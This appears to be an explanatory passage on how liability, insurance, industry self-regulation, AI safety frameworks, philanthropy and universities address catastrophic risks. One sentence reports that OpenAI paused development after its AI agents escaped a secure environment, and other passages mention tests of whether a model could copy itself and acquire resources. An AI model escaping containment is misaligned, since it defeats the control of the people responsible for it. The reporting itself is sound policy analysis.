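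The largest AI developers are worth far more than $20 billion, so they would pass the test in this example, but every company is judgment-proof for a global catastrophe. At $7 million a life, the figure Shulman and Thornley use, 10 million deaths amount to $70 trillion, more than seventy times Anthropic's valuation. Much of that valuation is also expected future profits, which would vanish after the disaster, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to sue.

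The model describes a company that only maximises profit, but executives and engineers have consciences, and they would also die in an extinction. Employees can resign in protest, as an Anthropic researcher did in 2026. However, limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they have even less at stake financially than the company does.

### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to require the company to insure itself for the full $100 billion. A fair premium equals the expected payout, which is $2 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it, so spending $200 million on the precaution would cut the premium by $1 billion. Few companies in this position would buy this insurance voluntarily, because 95% of the premium would cover harm that they could never have paid for anyway.

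| Rule facing the company | What the $200 million saves it | Net result of being careful |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $50 million | −$150 million |
| Negligence, no insurance | $100 million | −$100 million |
| Compulsory full insurance, and the insurer can check the precaution | $1 billion | +$800 million |
| Compulsory full insurance, and the insurer cannot check it | Nothing | −$200 million |

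Compulsory insurance also discourages projects that should not go ahead. The premium and the precaution together cost $1.2 billion. If the project is worth less than that to the company, the company will drop it.

Compulsory insurance works well only if insurers can check how careful companies are. If an insurer cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, it charges both the same, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to be careful. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of cover. It might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own money were at risk. Shavell again concludes in a later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they cannot. An insurer can check whether an AI company has guards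 on its data centres, but it is much harder to check whether the company's training methods have produced a trustworthy model, and the company may not know either.

Insurers also avoid catastrophic risks. A car insurer covers millions of drivers whose accidents are mostly unrelated, so it can predict its total bill well. An insurer that covered severe pandemics or AI disasters could face claims on most of its policies at once, and it would have no record of past claims to help it set a price. It might also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what it owes. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital between them, far too little to cover $70 trillion of harm.

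Nuclear power shows how much of a catastrophe's cost insurance can cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an American law of 1957, each plant carries private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law protects the industry from claims above that amount. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Japanese law set no limit on what the plant's owner, TEPCO, had to pay, but the company could not pay it all, and the government took control of it in 2012.

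Shavell's other remedies have drawbacks too. Requiring a minimum level of assets would keep out small companies that could easily afford the expected damage, if not the worst case. Extending liability to parent companies helps only if they have money and can control what the subsidiary does. The threat of prison can deter people who have no money left to lose, but punishment is costly for society. Safety regulation does not depend on anyone's ability to pay, but the government must know what to require, and companies are better placed to know that. Shavell suspects that a combination would work best.

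### Industries that police themselves

Companies in the same industry can also watch one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the best-known success, in American nuclear power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident did the industry a lot of harm, though it did little or no measurable harm to anyone's health. Executives at other utilities realised that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, and before the end of the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

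INPO sends teams of inspectors, including engineers on loan from other plants, to examine each plant every couple of years. It grades the plants and keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn at a meeting of their peers how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. This partly solves Shavell's problem, because the people checking how careful a company is know what to look for.

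Emergency reactor shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant is run, fell from several per reactor per year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Some of the credit belongs to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also tightened its rules after the accident. Rees thinks INPO's influence depended partly on the commission. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO complained about poor management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for new leadership, and the company's leaders left.

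Most of the utilities were also regional monopolies at the time, with prices set by state regulators. So a utility that spent more on training did not lose customers to a careless rival, and it could often recover the cost through its customers' bills.

Someone could order pieces of a dangerous virus from companies that make DNA and then assemble them, so in 2009 several leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Almost all of the benefit of screening goes to people who don't buy DNA, but screening costs money and delays orders, so companies that don't screen can undercut companies that do.

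Screening by DNA synthesis companies has had mixed results. MIT researchers, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers in a test shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. This suggests that even suppliers who screen can miss fairly simple tricks. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software failed to recognise many of them. The team worked with synthesis companies to improve the software before publishing, but it still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. This work shows that companies can improve screening when they want to. However, the industry's screening consortium can do nothing about a supplier that refuses to join, and some of the larger companies have asked governments to make screening compulsory.

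### AI safety frameworks

The AI industry tries to govern itself mainly through safety frameworks. In these published policies, a company states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing them in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Twelve companies had done so by the time METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, released its review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

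Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in helping to make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic would pause if it could not provide them in time. The company hoped that the rules would discipline its own staff and that competitors would copy them. It also expected that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments to act.

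Anthropic (2026) reports that, to meet its own rules, the company built software that screens users' questions and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons, and switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first one. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to publish frameworks, which had been voluntary.

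The thresholds were disappointing because a company may know its technology best and still not know whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

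Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap to a full score without new scientific advances. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was only 6%. These scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company might do more or less than it promises.

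Several companies have also weakened their promises. Stelling and colleagues tracked the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic announced its own.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Have outsiders test its safeguards; notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency | "May" give outsiders unredacted documents; "may" notify law enforcement |
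| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Set a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | No figure; the company may consider how much risk it adds compared with competitors |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if it cannot provide adequate safeguards in time | No promise to pause alone; public goals, regular risk reports and some outside review |

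Unlike the other two, Anthropic explained its change at length. It argued that one company might not be able to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. For example, it cited RAND's finding that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Competition also played a part. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

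The promise to pause was never as firm as it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The company kept its promises when the safeguards were manageable and withdrew the one that might have made it fall behind the frontier, which is roughly what the theory of incentives would predict.

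The new policy does require Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, submit it to outside experts. METR published a review of one of these reports in October 2026. But the company can still change the rules whenever it likes. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions of the policy between April and July 2026. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

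Other companies tie their standards to what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a particular threat, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold if a similar one is already available. Such a rule is reasonable for one company, since holding back a model does little good if people can get a similar one elsewhere. But if every company follows such a rule, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

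So far, the law does little to counter this pressure. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* puts Anthropic's revenue at roughly $10 billion a year, so the company would earn back the maximum fine in less than an hour. The fine applies only to promises a company has made, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

### Slowing down together

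By the summer of 2026, many people inside the AI companies thought that the industry should be able to slow down, but that any company that did so alone would lose out. More than 1,200 employees signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for pacing AI development. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each earn 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one races, it earns 12 and the other earns 2. Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn 5 instead of 8.

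Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated that, without new precautions, competition between developers or states had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than most researchers use for a global catastrophe.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to coordinate on slowing down, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him that day. Their motives were open to question. When Anthropic suggested a slowdown in June, days after filing to sell shares to the public, Bloomberg noted that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing", meaning advertising its products by stressing how dangerous they are. But a slowdown would hurt a company about to sell shares, and OpenAI said it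 was putting off its own share sale that year while it worked on safety.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but they object to what they call the "shortcut" of agreeing among themselves (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Their lead lawyer argued that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful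 companies governed its safety.

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, so the government seemed unlikely to help.

The plaintiffs will first have to prove that there was an agreement, and executives praising an essay in public may not amount to one. If there was an agreement, good intentions may be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against competitive bidding by its members. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that antitrust law does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful.

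Much may depend on what the companies agree to do. Amodei hoped for common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress. The standards would resemble those INPO has produced for decades. A limit on progress looks more like a cartel restricting output, even if its purpose is to prevent a disaster. A company can also stop on its own, without an agreement. Fortune reported that OpenAI did so for a second time in late September, after its agents escaped from another secure environment.

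## The case for nonprofits and philanthropy

A foundation with its own endowment doesn't have to satisfy customers and investors, as a company does, or whoever can remove it from office, as a government does. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that this lack of accountability, which critics usually treat as a fault, can also make foundations useful to a democracy.

Reich calls the useful role "discovery". Stanford PACS's *Just Giving*, a summary of his book of the same name, defines it as innovation over a long time horizon that helps a democracy experiment. Some ideas might be very valuable, but nobody will know for ten or twenty years. Politicians avoid them because a failure loses them votes and a success may come after they have left office. Companies avoid them unless they can sell the results. A foundation can pay for the experiment, and voters can't remove its trustees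 if the experiment fails. If it works, a government or a company can take it over, and voters or customers then decide whether to keep it.

Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,600 American public libraries. Each town had to provide the land and promise to spend a tenth of the grant's value every year on running its library.

The case for philanthropy applies well to catastrophic risks, because the benefits of preventing them are remote, uncertain and impossible to sell. Foundations can also wait for those benefits, since about 90% of American foundations have no closing date, according to *Perpetual Giving Machines*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review.

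Seth Baum, who runs the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thinks governments matter most for asteroids and nuclear weapons, markets have more to offer on AI and climate change, and biosecurity needs both. He thinks philanthropy has a role in all of these areas because it is versatile enough to do what markets and governments can't or won't.

The case is weak when a foundation pays for something a government would have funded anyway, or when nobody adopts the result. It can be hard to tell whether either is true, as two examples, one nuclear and one from AI, show.

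### A bank for nuclear fuel

Most power reactors run on uranium that contains 3% to 5% uranium-235. Weapons typically need about 90%, but the same kind of enrichment plant can produce both. A country that worries about suppliers cutting off its fuel has a legitimate reason to build such a plant, which also brings it closer to a bomb. If an impartial body kept a reserve of fuel for such countries, they would have less reason to build their own plants.

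People had long discussed such a reserve. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) $50 million to start one, using money from the investor Warren Buffett. According to NTI's *A “Breakthrough” in Global Cooperation to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, the offer required the IAEA to approve the reserve and raise another $100 million.

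The NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, listed the contributions made up to December 2008 (NNSA, 2008). Kuwait completed the match in 2009, bringing the total to about $157 million, according to NTI's *Warren E. Buffett*.

| Contributor | Amount |
|---|---|
| NTI, with Buffett's money | $50 million |
| United States | $50 million |
| European Union | €25 million (about $32 million) |
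| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
| Kuwait | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |

The matching condition partly solved the free-rider problem. Before Kuwait joined, governments had promised about $97 million, so the IAEA stood to lose Buffett's $50 million unless it raised another $3 million. Kuwait's $10 million therefore added $60 million to the bank. Suppose every dollar in the bank is worth two dollars to the world. Without a matching pledge, a selfish country would give $10 million only if it received more than half of the $20 million benefit. A selfish country in Kuwait's position would need only a little over a twelfth of the $120 million benefit. The incentive was weaker for the early contributors, who couldn't be sure that others would complete the match.

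The IAEA's board, which represents 35 member states, approved the bank on 3 December 2010. Several developing countries abstained, worried that the bank might be used to limit their right to enrich uranium. The agency then had to arrange transport through Russia and China, make the largest purchase in its history, and negotiate with Kazakhstan, which offered to host the bank. The bank opened on 17 October 2019, according to the IAEA, thirteen years after the pledge.

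Jawerth writes in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that the bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. That is typically enough to fill one large reactor or refuel it three times, and the world has about 440 reactors. The original pledges should cover the bank's costs until 2036.

NTI can fairly claim to have got the bank started. Governments could easily have afforded the whole sum, but they committed their $107 million only after a nonprofit made the first offer. Sam Nunn, NTI's co-chairman and a former US senator, said that a private group with flexible money can sometimes be "a catalyst for government action".

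It is much harder to tell whether the bank has made the world safer. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports, citing the plant that operates the bank, that nobody has ever asked for its fuel. The bank could still be useful, just as insurance can be useful without a claim. A better test is whether any country has decided against enrichment because of the bank. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, ten years before the bank had any fuel.

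The IAEA notes that Russia and the United States also keep fuel reserves, Russia's at Angarsk, and that Britain guarantees enrichment services. A country that fears political pressure from Moscow or Washington may trust the IAEA more, but Russia enriched part of the IAEA bank's stock, and the fuel may have to cross Russian territory to reach a customer.

### Early money for AI safety

Baum believes philanthropy funded almost all work on catastrophic risk from AI before the deep-learning boom of the 2010s. At the time, AI systems struggled to recognise everyday objects in photographs. No company had a product dangerous enough to need such research, and no minister would have gained votes by funding it.

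Donors supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which began in 2000 under another name, and later Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied, and that summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of them.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, provided larger and steadier funding. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to start a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley and $55 million in 2019 to start a policy centre at Georgetown University.

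Governments and companies adopted some of the results. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a small team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The team later became METR. By the end of 2023, Britain had founded what is now the AI Security Institute, whose annual budget is several times Musk's entire gift. AI companies now do much of the safety research.

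This sequence closely resembles Reich's model. Even without the donors, companies and governments would probably have become interested in AI safety once chatbots were in wide use, but the early grants paid for researchers and methods that were ready by then.

Donors also helped create the AI race. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and received more than $130 million in donations. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised it $30 million over three years and obtained a seat on its board, hoping to influence how it handled safety. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and became one of the leading AI developers. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

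Google and others were already building powerful AI, so the race might have happened without OpenAI, perhaps later. But Reich's argument is most convincing when a failed experiment costs only the donor's money. If OpenAI made the race faster and more dangerous, people who had no say in the experiment bear most of the added risk.

### When a funder leaves

The MacArthur Foundation supported work on nuclear risk for more than three decades. It gave the field about $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a final three-year programme of roughly $30 million, and it closed the programme in 2024.

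Joan Rohlfing, then NTI's president, cited the MacArthur Foundation's own estimate that it provided about 45% of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) puts the foundation's share lower, at about $15 million of $47 million a year, or roughly a third. On Toma's figures, the US government spends more than 1,300 times as much on nuclear forces as all private donors spend on nuclear issues.

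MacArthur's reasons for ending its nuclear grants weaken the view that foundations are patient. It could have waited indefinitely, but it gave up partly because it did not expect results within a decade. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that a review credited the grants with producing credible policy proposals and helping to keep diplomatic channels open. But the review found no "line-of-sight" to a stronger nuclear regime by 2025 or an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

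Rohlfing, whose organisation was one of MacArthur's largest grantees, suggests another cause for the foundation's withdrawal. It had a new president, its senior nuclear officer had left, and nobody at the top was defending the programme. She says MacArthur never explained why it abandoned the field instead of trying a different strategy. Even a foundation whose endowment can last for centuries may drop a programme when its president or programme officers change, which happens every few years.

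To help its grantees adjust, the foundation offered ten of the most important organisations flexible funding while they looked for other donors. Nearly half found some, but most worried about keeping up their work. Some grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave it.

Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give about $10 million a year. She was more worried about losing large, flexible, multi-year grants. Without them, groups find it hard to keep experts or take risks. According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, by February 2024 grantees thought the nuclear field was struggling more than the others MacArthur was leaving, partly because it had so few other funders.

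A little new money has since arrived. In April 2025 several donors, including Longview and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, launched a consortium with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about a third of what MacArthur used to spend, though the members may also make grants separately. Nearly 500 projects applied in the first round, and the consortium funded twelve of them (about 2.4%) for a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

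The FTX Future Fund disappeared much faster. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched it in February 2022. According to Fortune (2022), it planned to give at least $100 million and possibly $1 billion in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by 1 September. One $10 million grant went to a startup working on a COVID vaccine.

In November FTX collapsed, and the fund's staff resigned, writing that there were "many committed grants" the fund could not honour (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Some university researchers never received the money promised to them, while others tried to return grants before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. The Alignment Research Center, for example, said it would return $1.25 million.

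A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that had received FTX money, agreed to pay almost $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate. So a grant from an unreliable donor can be worse than no grant, because the charity may have to repay it after hiring people and starting work.

Donors can also do serious damage by changing their minds. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people if a nuclear winter, an extreme pandemic or a collapse of the electricity supply ruins normal farming. It is one of the few organisations that work mainly on resilience, the last of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three layers of defence. For years, most of its money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes donations from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others.

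At the end of 2024 ALLFED learned that the fund would give it far less because the fund was moving towards AI safety. In spring 2025 Denkenberger asked for $800,000 over the year in *ALLFED emergency appeal* and warned that the group would otherwise have to halve its budget. ALLFED reported that by November it had halved its team and programmes and paused several food-security projects. To keep its core staff and main projects going for a year, it was then seeking about $400,000 on top of what it expected from large funders.

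David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, accepts that AI safety should receive more money than resilience. However, ALLFED's annual needs were less than 1% of what the same donor community was giving to AI safety, so he argues that moving that amount would hardly affect AI work but might save most of the research on emergency food. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and another ALLFED supporter's estimate of the group's cost-effectiveness is much lower than its own. Still, the same reasoning underlies Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' advice to fund all the layers when the budget is large.

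One of philanthropy's advantages is that it is free to move money quickly towards the largest risk. Ord's estimates would justify a large shift towards AI, but moving most of the money at once causes problems.

Having several funders makes a field safer only if they decide independently. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of five funders has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance of losing all five that year is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵) if they decide independently, but 10%, the same as with one funder, if they all react to the same evidence in the same way. Many donors to work on catastrophic risk share advisers and read the same research, so their decisions are far from independent. ALLFED says that most funders in the field have shifted the vast majority of their efforts towards AI and the biological risks it creates.

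### Donors and democracy

Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that a small and unrepresentative group has too much influence over the study of existential risk. Billionaires and millionaires provide a disproportionate share of the money and often serve as advisers. Most of the researchers are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

Cremer and Kemp's criticism is partly about values. They say the most influential work in the field combines three uncommon beliefs: that people should be free to become something more than human, that the best future contains the greatest total wellbeing (total utilitarianism), and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. On Bostrom's definition of existential risk, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress could count as an existential catastrophe. Few people would put that in the same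 category as extinction. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes total utilitarianism.

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings makes a more general objection in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022). She argues that philanthropy can damage equality between citizens even when it does good, because donors gain power over matters that citizens should decide together and may treat the people they help as unable to judge their own interests. On this view, showing that a grant saved lives doesn't fully answer the objection, because the people it saved still had no say.

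Defenders of philanthropy can reply that without a private grant, there would often be no grant at all. Congress dropped pandemic money after COVID-19, and no government quickly replaced MacArthur's funding. Elections also exclude most of the people with something at stake, because foreigners and future generations cannot vote. Toma adds that private money pays for a check on governments, which matters when a single leader may be able to start a nuclear war.

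Donors don't need unusual ethics to justify most work on catastrophic risk. Shulman and Thornley argued for spending hundreds of billions of dollars while counting only benefits to Americans alive now. Ethics matters more to how donors rank the risks. A donor who cares mainly about the far future may put AI well ahead of famine, while one who cares mainly about people alive today could easily spend more on emergency food.

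Reich himself replies that a foundation can run an experiment but cannot make the public adopt it. The fuel bank fits this description, because Buffett's money was useless until the IAEA's board agreed. But donors can influence governments long before anybody votes, because their choice of which researchers to fund helps shape the advice ministers hear. Cremer and Kemp point out that a report by the UN Secretary-General has taken up the idea of existential risk, and that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, passes researchers' advice to the British government.

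Other replies to Reich doubt that discovery can justify so much private power. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* says only that discovery may "mitigate somewhat" the harm that plutocratic institutions do to a democracy. *Perpetual Giving Machines* raises the concern that the argument proves either too little or too much, and that private money may displace public provision. In the United States, taxpayers also share the cost of gifts, because donors can deduct them from their taxable income.

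Cremer and Kemp want surveys and public deliberation to play a larger part in deciding which risks are worth taking. A foundation could do this voluntarily, for example by letting a randomly chosen panel of citizens allocate part of its budget. It would lose some speed and some freedom to back unpopular ideas, both of which Reich values.

Many small donors could also pool their money, so that no single person decides where it goes. ALLFED's appeal was a small test of this. Readers who commented on it reported gifts of $100 to about $6,000, but the group still had to halve its staff.

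## The case for universities

Donors fund much of the research on catastrophic risk, and academics do much of it. Several of those academics have argued that universities are particularly well suited to the work. They point out that universities employ experts in every relevant subject, have the standing to make a strange idea respectable, train the people other institutions hire, and last for centuries. Tenure also protects professors who reach unwelcome conclusions. Most people who make these arguments have spent their careers in universities, and some of them also severely criticize how universities treat unusual research.

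### Experts from many fields

S. M. Amadae, who directs Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, notes in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) that volcanic eruptions, climate change and nuclear winter can all cause food shortages, so one measure may help against several risks. Daniel Holz, the physicist who founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, thinks the danger from AI is usually "AI plus something else", such as AI and nuclear command. Anyone studying that combination has to understand both machine learning and missile-warning systems. Few people understand both, but a large university probably employs experts in each.

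Researchers in different disciplines won't necessarily talk to each other. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, calls his job "academic engineering". In interviews for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he said he wanted to connect researchers "horizontally" across disciplines and "vertically" to policymakers and technology companies. The foundation's grant paid for five postdoctoral researchers, advised by senior Cambridge academics. Other funders then paid for specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy. A think tank could assemble the same group, but it would have to recruit the senior academics that Cambridge already had.

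### Making a strange subject respectable

Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012 as a "reputational counterweight" that would use Cambridge's name to move neglected risks away from the fringe. That spring, Price had told Rees that people regarded some of the risks they hoped to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that was why the project was important (Price, 2022, *Risk and Scientific Reputation*).

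Price worries about what he calls reputation traps, in which scientists avoid a discredited subject because taking it seriously would damage their own standing, and nobody listens to the people already working on it. Scientists often correct such mistakes eventually. Colleagues dismissed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, but the two later won a Nobel prize. Because of the delay, some patients waited longer for a good treatment. If colleagues dismissed someone who had noticed a new route to a pandemic, millions of people might die.

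Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $5 million to investigate a warning about a disaster that would do $100 billion of harm. If the warning is correct, the investigation has a 1-in-10 chance of leading someone to prevent the disaster. It is worth paying for if

(chance that the warning is correct) × 0.1 × $100 billion > $5 million

which is true whenever that chance is above 1 in 2,000. So a scientist can think a warning is almost certainly wrong and still want somebody to check it.

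But there are too many fringe claims for anyone to spend $5 million on each. Price's main example, cold fusion, illustrates this. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion near room temperature, but most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed. In 2011 Price bet a physicist friend a dinner that an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, might have a cold fusion reactor. By 2015 Price thought the evidence was growing, though not conclusive. Rossi's American backer later said it had never been able to reproduce his results. Price argued only that respectable scientists should look, and a Google-funded team, mostly from universities, eventually did. In 2019 it reported finding no sign of cold fusion.

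A university's reputation is useful only if its researchers reject some warnings. Rees wants CSER to work out which threats belong on a risk register and which can be dismissed as science fiction.

Work on catastrophic risk can also hurt a university's reputation. Price (2023) describes a *Washington Post* article about how "elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse", which quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". In May 2023, shortly before the article appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It is hard to know how much Cambridge's reputation contributed to their decision to sign, because they had also watched their own systems improve.

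### Bringing rivals together

In *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, Rees (2017) says that politicians concentrate on what is urgent, local and likely to get them re-elected. He thinks universities, which are among the most international institutions, should use their "convening power" to gather experts on longer-term threats. Scientists also cross political divides more easily than most people. During the Cold War, the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides, and the board of SESAME, a physics laboratory in Jordan, includes Israelis and Iranians.

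CSER tried this with AI in January 2015, when it helped the Future of Life Institute organise a conference in Puerto Rico. Researchers from Google, DeepMind and other AI groups met academics and policymakers with no journalists present, so they could speak freely. Thousands of researchers later signed an open letter from the meeting, which called for work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable. A company that invited its competitors to such a meeting would probably have aroused more suspicion.

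But the Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit, governments run SESAME, and Pugwash consists of loosely connected national groups. Rees (2017), in *Watching the doomsday clock together*, also recommends that Britain copy JASON, a group of leading American academics who spend about six weeks together every summer advising the government on national security. The Pentagon pays them, but they choose their own new members. In most of these examples, the scientists' independence mattered, not who hosted the meeting. Universities helped mainly by paying many of them for the rest of the year and leaving them free to attend.

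### The people other institutions hire

Governments, companies and nonprofits all recruit from universities, and Rees points out that academics influence one generation of students after another. In 2025 CSER started a one-year master's degree in global risk, with about 30 students from 14 countries in its first class. Physics Today reports that they are going into finance, the civil service, think tanks and other fields. Chicago offers undergraduates a course called "Are we doomed?", and more than 100 students have taken part in its summer research programme since 2022.

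These numbers are tiny compared with the number of biologists and computer scientists who graduate every year, whose ordinary training may matter more. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) argues that people who think about governing science focus too much on laws, when what scientists learn about their responsibilities and expect of one another also affects how a technology develops.

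Her main historical example is research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments, although nobody had yet been harmed. As far as anyone can tell, all of them complied. The following year, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines that matched laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Governments based much of their later regulation on these guidelines.

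The organisers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda, and only one bioethicist attended. Critics have asked whether the scientists were trying to head off stricter rules. Rees doubts that such an agreement would hold today, because biologists now work in many more countries and face more competitive and commercial pressure. University laboratories also carry out some of the riskiest experiments.

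### Tenure and its limits

The American Association of University Professors made the standard case for tenure in 1940. If a university can dismiss professors only for serious cause, they are free to publish what the evidence shows, and the job security helps attract able people who could earn more elsewhere. This freedom is valuable in work on catastrophic risk, where a finding may embarrass a government, a donor or a powerful company. An employee who thinks her company's AI model is dangerous may have to resign before she can say so in public, while a tenured professor can say so repeatedly and keep her job.

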